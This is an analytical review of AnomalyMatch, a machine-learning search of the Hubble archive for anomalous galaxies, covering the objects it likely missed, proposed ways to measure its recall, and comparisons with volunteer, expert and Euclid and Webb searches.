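The network would probably miss anomalies unlike any in its training set, as O'Ryan and Gómez concede, but it can also miss well-known types. In the Galaxy Zoo test, 112 "odd" galaxies scored below 0.2, equal to about 16% of the 704 anomalies left to find. Many of the 112 were ring galaxies. Overlapping pairs and galaxies with two cores often ranked low too, as did some mergers with weak tidal features.

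Gómez and O'Ryan say the network failed to learn ring galaxies for lack of labelled examples, but they chose the 200 labelled anomalies at random from 924. If 20 of the 924 had been ring galaxies, the chance of choosing none would have been less than 1%. The network therefore probably had a few labelled examples, unless ring galaxies were very scarce among the 924.

Labelling rounds do not reliably fix such a gap, because the astronomer starts at the top of the ranking and so rarely sees objects with low scores. In the Hubble search, only 134 of the 375 labelled anomalies were of types other than mergers and lenses. The low count of overlapping galaxies fits this pattern, but O'Ryan and Gómez do not report how many overlapping galaxies they had labelled.

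### Objects larger than the cutout

The largest sources filled their cutouts and got low scores. At a redshift of 0.2, a cutout covers about 80,000 light-years, enough for most of a large galaxy. At the distance of the galaxy M87, it covers only about 2,000 light-years, and M87's jet is nearly three times that long.

The search could have missed a nearby merger or ring galaxy in the same way. The astronomers could zoom out in ESASky, but only after some part of the object had scored highly. They probably missed few discoveries this way, since astronomers have already studied most galaxies that look so large.

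In their search of James Webb images, Dima and colleagues avoided the problem by making each cutout 3.5 times as wide as the source's estimated radius and then rescaling all the cutouts to the same number of pixels.

### Faint, spread-out light

The tendrils of a jellyfish galaxy and the tidal tails of an old merger can be barely brighter than the sky. O'Ryan and Gómez acknowledge that they did not optimise the cutouts for such faint features and that the search may have missed jellyfish galaxies.

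One reason the search could have missed faint features is its contrast setting. O'Ryan and colleagues set it to 0.05, a fifth of the default in Astropy, the software library they used. A lower setting spreads the 256 shades of grey over a wider range of brightness, which leaves fewer shades for faint features. In a cutout of mostly empty sky, a feature as bright as the typical noise would stand out from the background by about seven shades, compared with about 25 at the default setting. JPEG compression can then blur the remaining detail.

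Dima and colleagues used a different stretch, which brightens faint features without saturating the bright core of a galaxy:

$$\text{MTF}(x; m) = \frac{(m-1)\,x}{(2m-1)\,x - m}$$

Here *x* is a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and *m* is the brightness that becomes medium grey. If *m* is 0.1, a pixel at 5% of the range appears at 32%. The proportional stretch used for Hubble would leave it at 5%.

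The problem is worse for distant galaxies. O'Ryan and colleagues point out that beyond a redshift of about 1, F814W images mainly show young stars, so a tidal tail can disappear from them once its burst of star formation has faded.

### Colour, spectra and change over time

Some objects are unusual in ways that a single grey image cannot show. O'Ryan and Gómez mention Voorwerps in their introduction as an example of rare systems, but their results include none. A Voorwerp is a cloud of gas that is lit up by an active galactic nucleus and shines most strongly in a green line of oxygen. The F814W filter blocks this light unless the galaxy is distant enough for redshift to move the line into the near-infrared.

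Astronomers usually identify active nuclei from spectra, in samples of a few thousand, but the Hubble search found only eight. An active nucleus stands out in an image cutout only if it is bright enough to look like a point of light at the galaxy's centre.

A supernova in a single image can look like an ordinary star in front of a galaxy. An earlier image without the extra point of light would distinguish the two, but AnomalyMatch scored each cutout separately. By contrast, Sreejith and Nichol searched for variable stars only among objects with at least 30 brightness measurements.

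### What the new finds suggest about surveys

O'Ryan and Gómez argue that their unreferenced finds show "exceptional potential" for survey telescopes. If about 65% of the anomalies were unreferenced even in Hubble's mostly targeted observations, a survey of sky that nobody has examined closely should contain many more.

Much of the Hubble data already came from surveys, which weakens the contrast between Hubble and a survey. O'Ryan and colleagues found that their interacting galaxies clustered in the fields of large Hubble surveys, including COSMOS, which covers two square degrees.

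The argument is still a reasonable prediction of what new surveys contain, but it doesn't indicate what share of that AnomalyMatch would find. *The promise of self-supervised and active learning for Strong Lens discovery*, for example, describes a search that used Protege on 3.7 million galaxies from the ground-based Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS). Of the 140 good lens candidates it found, 81 (58%) were new. But it recovered only about 22% of the 107 good candidates that earlier searches had found in the same survey.

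Low recall matters little to an astronomer who wants a few new lenses to study, but one who wants to know how often galaxies merge would have to correct the count for the mergers that the search missed.

### How to measure recall

The easiest check would use the review O'Ryan has already done. If the false-alarm rate rose steeply towards the 5,000th cutout, recognisable anomalies were becoming scarce. If it stayed near 12%, many more probably lie just below that point in the ranking. O'Ryan and Gómez do not report how the rate changed along the list.

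They could also check the ranks of catalogued lenses, since they have a score for every cutout. Gómez and O'Ryan cite a search of the Hubble Legacy Archive that found 252 lens candidates, and O'Ryan's own 189 are also available. They would have to leave out any lens in the training set. Somebody should also first reinspect the catalogued lenses, because when the KiDS team regraded 358 known candidates, they judged 206 to be only possible lenses and 45 not to be lenses. Known lenses also tend to be obvious, so this test would probably overestimate recall.

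A rough version of this check is already possible for AnomalyMatch's search of James Webb images. *The COSMOS-Web Lens Survey (COWLS) III* (2025) reports 99 strong lenses that scored at least 6 out of 12 in a visual inspection of about 43,000 galaxies. Dima and colleagues searched the same field, and their list includes ten lenses marked as already found by that survey, not counting the 11 they used for training. This suggests a recall of between a tenth and a fifth, allowing for lenses that may not have been in the images they could access. They inspected the top 1,000 of 614,015 cutouts, a share about 30 times as large as in the Hubble search. They warn that they may have missed subtler lenses because they trained the network only on the clearest ones.

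Checking known lenses can also show why a search misses some of them. In the KiDS search, many of the missed lenses that the team examined most closely had been grouped with galaxies that resembled the lens's central galaxy, whether or not those galaxies had arcs. In one case, image processing had removed almost all the light before the image reached the network.

Simulated lenses would allow a more controlled test. An astronomer could add artificial arcs of known size and brightness to ordinary galaxies in the original mosaics, make cutouts in the usual way, and count how many ranked in the top 5,000. This would show how faint an arc could be before the network missed it. The result would depend on how realistic the arcs were, and would apply only to lenses.

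Inspecting a random sample from lower in the ranking would cover every type that a person can recognise. The sample should be split by rank, because anomalies are probably much more common just below 5,000th place than near the bottom. The estimated number of missed cutouts is

$$\hat{N}_{\text{missed}} = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

where *N_h* is the number of cutouts in one range of ranks, *n_h* is the number inspected and *k_h* is the number that show anomalies. Suppose that 200 of 500 cutouts from ranks 5,001 to 50,000 showed anomalies. The whole range would then contain about 18,000 such cutouts, or roughly 4,900 objects at 3.7 cutouts each. The bottom of the ranking is harder to check. If 2,000 random cutouts from the other 99.5 million showed no anomalies, there could still be up to about 150,000 anomalous cutouts among them, at 95% confidence.

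Repeating the training with other seeds would show how much the list depends on chance. In the Galaxy Zoo test with six starting anomalies, the AUPRC averaged 0.06 across nine seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The Hubble search started with only three anomalies, and O'Ryan and Gómez report a single final run.

The overlap between two runs also gives an estimate of the total, by a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. If the runs find *n₁* and *n₂* anomalies and have *m* in common, the total is about

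$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Two runs that each found 1,176 anomalies and shared half of them would suggest a total of 2,352. That estimate assumes the runs are independent, but two networks trained on the same labels would tend to miss the same objects, so the estimate would be too low.

A second search would work better with a different program. Sreejith and Nichol combined PineForest and Protege to search 10,000 Euclid images and kept 29 lenses and lens candidates. They checked published catalogues of Euclid lenses, and nine of the candidates were not in them.

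## How does the search compare with others, and where has the tool been used since?

Volunteers, experts and other programs have also searched large sets of images for rare galaxies. These searches differ mainly in how much of the inspection people did themselves.

### Looking at every image

Galaxy Zoo volunteers viewed the 61,578 galaxies in the test collection about 2.5 million times in total, and 924 met the 90% vote threshold for oddness. The volunteers' answers to other questions about each galaxy also produced ordinary shape classifications.

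In a search cited by Gómez and O'Ryan, Garvin and colleagues (2022) worked with volunteers and found 252 candidate gravitational lenses across the Hubble Legacy Archive. The AnomalyMatch list has 140 lenses and 39 cluster arcs, but mergers also filled some of its limited places.

Experts inspected 42,660 sources in James Webb images for the COSMOS-Web Lens Survey and found 419 candidate lenses, according to Dima and colleagues. The survey team called 17 of them "spectacular". Dima and colleagues report that, even for these, over half of the 32 experts recognised a lens on first inspection, so a search by a single person could easily miss good candidates.

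### Ranking the images first

In *Astronomaly at scale*, Etsebeth and colleagues (2024) used Astronomaly to rank about 4 million galaxies and found 1,635 anomalies in the top 2,000. That 82% precision is close to the 88% in the Hubble search, but the top 2,000 made up 0.05% of their images, ten times the share that O'Ryan and Gómez reviewed.

Stein and colleagues (2022) searched 76 million images by similarity and reported 1,192 candidate lenses. In this kind of search, a network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar-looking images get similar lists. An astronomer can then pick a known lens and retrieve the images with the closest embeddings. The search can start from one example, but Gómez and O'Ryan point out that a few may not cover the variety within a class.

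Astronomers can also use embeddings to look for outliers without any examples. In *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) processed 365,513 images from the Euclid space telescope with DINOv2, a network already trained on about 142 million ordinary pictures, and did no further training. They used it to describe each galaxy with 384 numbers. Their software picked out 1,681 anomaly candidates, but they caution that the list depends on the settings and consists mostly of image-quality problems. They give no count of real astrophysical anomalies.

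Xie and colleagues also tested the embeddings on ordinary classification, using labels for 1% of the images. They scored each task by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the two classes. The score was between 0.80 and 0.86 on three tasks. On the fourth, telling spirals from other disk galaxies, one class made up only 3% of the images and the score fell to 0.48. Retraining the last part of the network raised it only to 0.52. A rare class is evidently still hard to learn from few labels, even with good general-purpose embeddings.

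### One person and 10,000 Euclid images

Sreejith and Nichol combined embeddings with feedback in their search of 283,354 Euclid images. Sreejith labelled the first 1,800 images in Protege, but retraining began to fail because the laptop ran out of memory. She then passed those labels to PineForest, which handles large numbers better, and labelled another 8,200 images.

This produced 799 unusual objects, and both researchers then examined them more closely:

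| Type | First count | Kept after the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Merging galaxies and merger remnants | 270 | 270 |
| Ring galaxies | 214 | 202 |
| Peculiar galaxies | 202 | 202 |
| Jellyfish-like galaxies | 66 | 52 |
| Gravitational lenses | 35 | 29 |
| Collisional ring galaxies | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 799 | 762 |

A second look showed that five supposed lenses were ring galaxies and four supposed rings were likely lenses. The Hubble catalogue had no such check, so it may contain similar errors.

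Sreejith and Nichol found 202 ring galaxies, far more than the 14 of both kinds in the Hubble list. They started with well-resolved galaxies and inspected 3.5% of them, so their sample could include many more rings than a list of 1,339 objects could.

Their 10,000 labels don't include the ones they used to remove defects beforehand. For that, they labelled the top 5% of 326,642 images in an initial ranking, or about 16,000 images, so preparing the data took more labels than the search.

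### Networks, volunteers and experts together

The Euclid team developed a combined method for finding lenses on an early release covering 63 square degrees, where it produced about 600 candidates. In November 2026, Lines, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A*, applied an improved version to 2,000 square degrees:

1. They started with about 900 million detected sources and removed stars, saturated sources and galaxies too faint to show a lens. This left 68 million.
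2. Five networks from different teams scored all 68 million. The researchers combined the scores according to how well each network had done on a test set.
3. Volunteers examined the 220,000 most promising images and another 50,000 chosen at random. Between six and 25 people initially assessed each one.
4. Experts graded the 30,000 or so images that the volunteers considered likely lenses, with an average of ten experts per image.

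The result was 15,072 high-confidence lens candidates. The experts considered 6,073 of them sure and 8,999 probable. The largest uniform catalogue from earlier imaging had around 3,000. Forecasts suggested that about 23,000 lenses should be discoverable in this area. If that is right and the candidates are real, the new catalogue contains roughly two-thirds of those lenses.

This took 6,975 volunteers and 67 experts. At six people per image, the volunteers made at least 1.6 million classifications, an average of more than 230 each. The median was 25, so a minority of the volunteers made most of the classifications. The experts gave about 300,000 grades, or roughly 4,500 each.

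The team could also train the networks on the earlier Euclid data, which gave them a better start than the three disks gave AnomalyMatch. For two of the best networks, experts rejected none of the 1,000 highest-scoring images. Lines and colleagues still consider experts more reliable than networks at telling lenses from lookalikes.

The 50,000 random images let the team estimate how common detectable lenses are among all 68 million sources, including those the networks ranked low. Nothing in the Hubble search served this purpose. The estimate can't be very precise, because even if the catalogue contained every lens, a random sample of that size would include only about 11.

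### Why the yields cannot be ranked

| Search | Images searched | Images people inspected | Finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo volunteers | 61,578 | All | 924 odd galaxies |
| COSMOS-Web experts | 42,660 | All | 419 candidate lenses |
| Etsebeth and colleagues | About 4 million | Top 2,000 | 1,635 anomalies |
| Stein and colleagues | 76 million | A shortlist | 1,192 candidate lenses |
| Sreejith and Nichol | 283,354 | 10,000 | 762 unusual galaxies |
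| Lines and colleagues | 68 million | 270,000 | 15,072 high-confidence candidate lenses |
| O'Ryan and Gómez | 99.6 million | 1,339, after removing duplicates | 1,176 anomalies |
| Dima and colleagues | 614,015 | Top 1,000 in each round | 58 candidate lenses |

The Euclid lens search made one find per 4,500 images and the Hubble search made one per 85,000. These rates are not directly comparable, because the Euclid team had discarded more than 90% of its sources before counting, while the Hubble set still included star fields, false detections and several cutouts of the same galaxy.

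The finds also differ in rarity. Fewer than one galaxy in 1,000 is a strong lens, whereas mergers are fairly common. The standard for counting an object as a find varies too, from one astronomer's opinion to the combined grades of about ten experts.

The length of the list matters even more. The Euclid volunteers inspected the top 0.3% of the ranking. The same share of the Hubble cutouts would be about 320,000, compared with the 5,000 that O'Ryan and Gómez took. The pair would have found more anomalies in a list 64 times as long, but probably with a higher rate of false alarms.

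Lines and colleagues note that the typical lensed ring should have a radius of only about 0.4 arcseconds, too small for most ground-based telescopes to resolve. Hubble and Webb can resolve such rings but image only a small area of sky at a time. Euclid covers a wide area and can resolve many of them.

Even a controlled comparison can depend on how many images are counted. When Sreejith and Nichol compared programs on the same Euclid images, Astronomaly found ten more disturbed galaxies than Protege in the first 100 images, but only one more in the next 100, with no further training.

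The table does support a comparison of labour. The Euclid experts gave about 20 grades for every high-confidence lens in the catalogue. In the Hubble search, O'Ryan classified 1,339 objects to get 1,176 anomalies, although he and Gómez also looked at an unknown number of images during the labelling rounds. As a result of this smaller effort, the Hubble list has no second opinions and probably misses most of the archive's anomalies.

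### Was it the first search of its kind?

O'Ryan and Gómez searched only part of the archive, but they call their anomaly search the first of its kind. ESA/Hubble made the same claim in its announcement.

At least two earlier searches overlapped substantially with AnomalyMatch's. Garvin and colleagues looked for lenses across the archive, and in 2023 O'Ryan and colleagues scored the same set of cutouts for interacting galaxies. Mergers and lenses make up about two-thirds of the anomalies in the AnomalyMatch list, so most of the finds are of types that researchers had already searched for systematically in the archive.

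Each earlier search looked for one type of object, and anything else it found was a by-product. AnomalyMatch ranked many types together, and O'Ryan and Gómez kept whatever they found interesting. The claim to be first is reasonable if it means the first large search of these images for anomalies in general, but others had already searched the archive systematically for particular types of rare object.

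### The public code

When O'Ryan and Gómez released their preprint in May 2025, AnomalyMatch was available on ESA Datalabs, but the open-source release was waiting for ESA to approve a licence. In June, Gómez and O'Ryan gave the licence on the project page as "ESA permissive". Permissive licences generally let other people use, change and redistribute software with few conditions. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, had listed the code's GitHub repository by 7 July, three months before the journal accepted the Hubble paper.

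The public version of AnomalyMatch has gained features that would have helped with the Hubble search. According to Gómez and O'Ryan's instructions, it now accepts images with any number of channels, so an astronomer could train it on Euclid's visible-light band and three infrared bands together. The starting weights from ImageNet cover only red, green and blue, so the software starts each extra channel with the average of those three sets of weights and adjusts it during training.

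### Scoring without stored cutouts

In the Hubble search, AnomalyMatch could score only cutouts that already existed as files. The newer version can create cutouts as it runs, using Cutana, a program from the same group at ESA.

The usual astronomy function makes cutouts one at a time. Cutana opens a large Euclid image, called a tile, and extracts a batch of sources from it at once, while monitoring the available memory. Gómez and colleagues report that with four parallel workers it can process all 30 million sources in Euclid's first quick release in under four hours. That is more than 2,000 cutouts per second, over four times the average rate at which AnomalyMatch scored the Hubble images, so making the cutouts should not delay a search, at least on similar hardware.

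By comparison, Xie and colleagues estimate that their service took about 48 hours to make 365,513 Euclid cutouts, roughly two per second. It saved the cutouts for public release, so the two rates are for slightly different tasks.

To use Cutana with AnomalyMatch, an astronomer prepares a catalogue that lists each source's coordinates and the image files that cover it. Cutana extracts the cutouts and AnomalyMatch scores them directly, which saves storage. At 100 by 100 pixels and one byte per pixel, single-band cutouts of the 900 million sources in Euclid's first main data release would take about nine terabytes.

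AnomalyMatch now saves the brightness settings with the trained network and passes them to Cutana, so that the training images and the images being scored are brightened in the same way. If the software brightened faint light more strongly in the training images, the same arc would look different in the two sets and could get a different score.

Gómez and colleagues have since made Cutana public as well. Its latest release, version 0.2.1, came out in May 2026. Cutana is tuned for Euclid and requires one file per filter and particular labels in the file headers, so it would need some adaptation to work with Hubble's mosaics.

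### Lenses in James Webb images

The main published use of AnomalyMatch since the Hubble search has been to look for lenses in James Webb surveys. Dima and colleagues started with 400 nominal images and 11 of the 17 "spectacular" lenses, the ones for which they could match suitable images. Each training cycle used 20,000 unlabelled cutouts and had 250 steps, two and a half times the number Gómez and O'Ryan recommend. Dima and colleagues do not report testing shorter cycles.

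After each round they inspected the 1,000 highest-scoring images, added any lenses to the training set and trained again, until no new lenses appeared. They report that searching several large surveys this way takes hours on a single graphics processor. Four experts then graded the 58 candidates:

| Grade | Candidates | New as lenses | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear) | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| B (plausible) | 16 | 10 | 63% |
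| C (weak) | 26 | 18 | 69% |

The lowest grade has the highest share of new lenses, and Dima and colleagues warn that false lenses probably contribute to this. An object that isn't a lens is unlikely to appear in the literature as one. The nine new grade A candidates are the search's most secure discoveries.

The "New" column in their preprint's table of lenses appears to be reversed. It marks 37 lenses as "False", the same number that the text describes as new, and marks the ones already found by the COSMOS-Web survey as "True".

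The Webb search found 58 lenses in lists of 1,000 images, while the Hubble review had a precision of 88%. The two results aren't directly comparable because only lenses counted in the Webb search, so every merger or ring near the top was a false alarm. The Webb search is a better guide to how much work an astronomer faces when looking for one rare type of object.

### Plans for Webb and Euclid

Dima and colleagues plan to extend the search to the whole Webb archive. They would first need a consistent way to detect sources and measure their sizes in observations with very different exposure times, which they consider difficult but feasible.

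Gómez and colleagues were also connecting Cutana to ESA Datalabs for Euclid's first main data release. Nobody appears to have published a search of Euclid images with AnomalyMatch as of early December 2026. Computing time should not be the obstacle, since at the average speed of the Hubble run, AnomalyMatch could score the 68 million sources from the Euclid lens search in less than two days and all 900 million detections in a little over three weeks.

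Such a search would probably add little to the 15,072 lenses that the Euclid team has already catalogued. It could be more useful for types of object that have received less attention, such as ring galaxies. Sreejith and Nichol know of no dedicated catalogue of these galaxies from Euclid's quick release. However, AnomalyMatch would need enough labelled rings to avoid the low scores it gave them in the Galaxy Zoo test.
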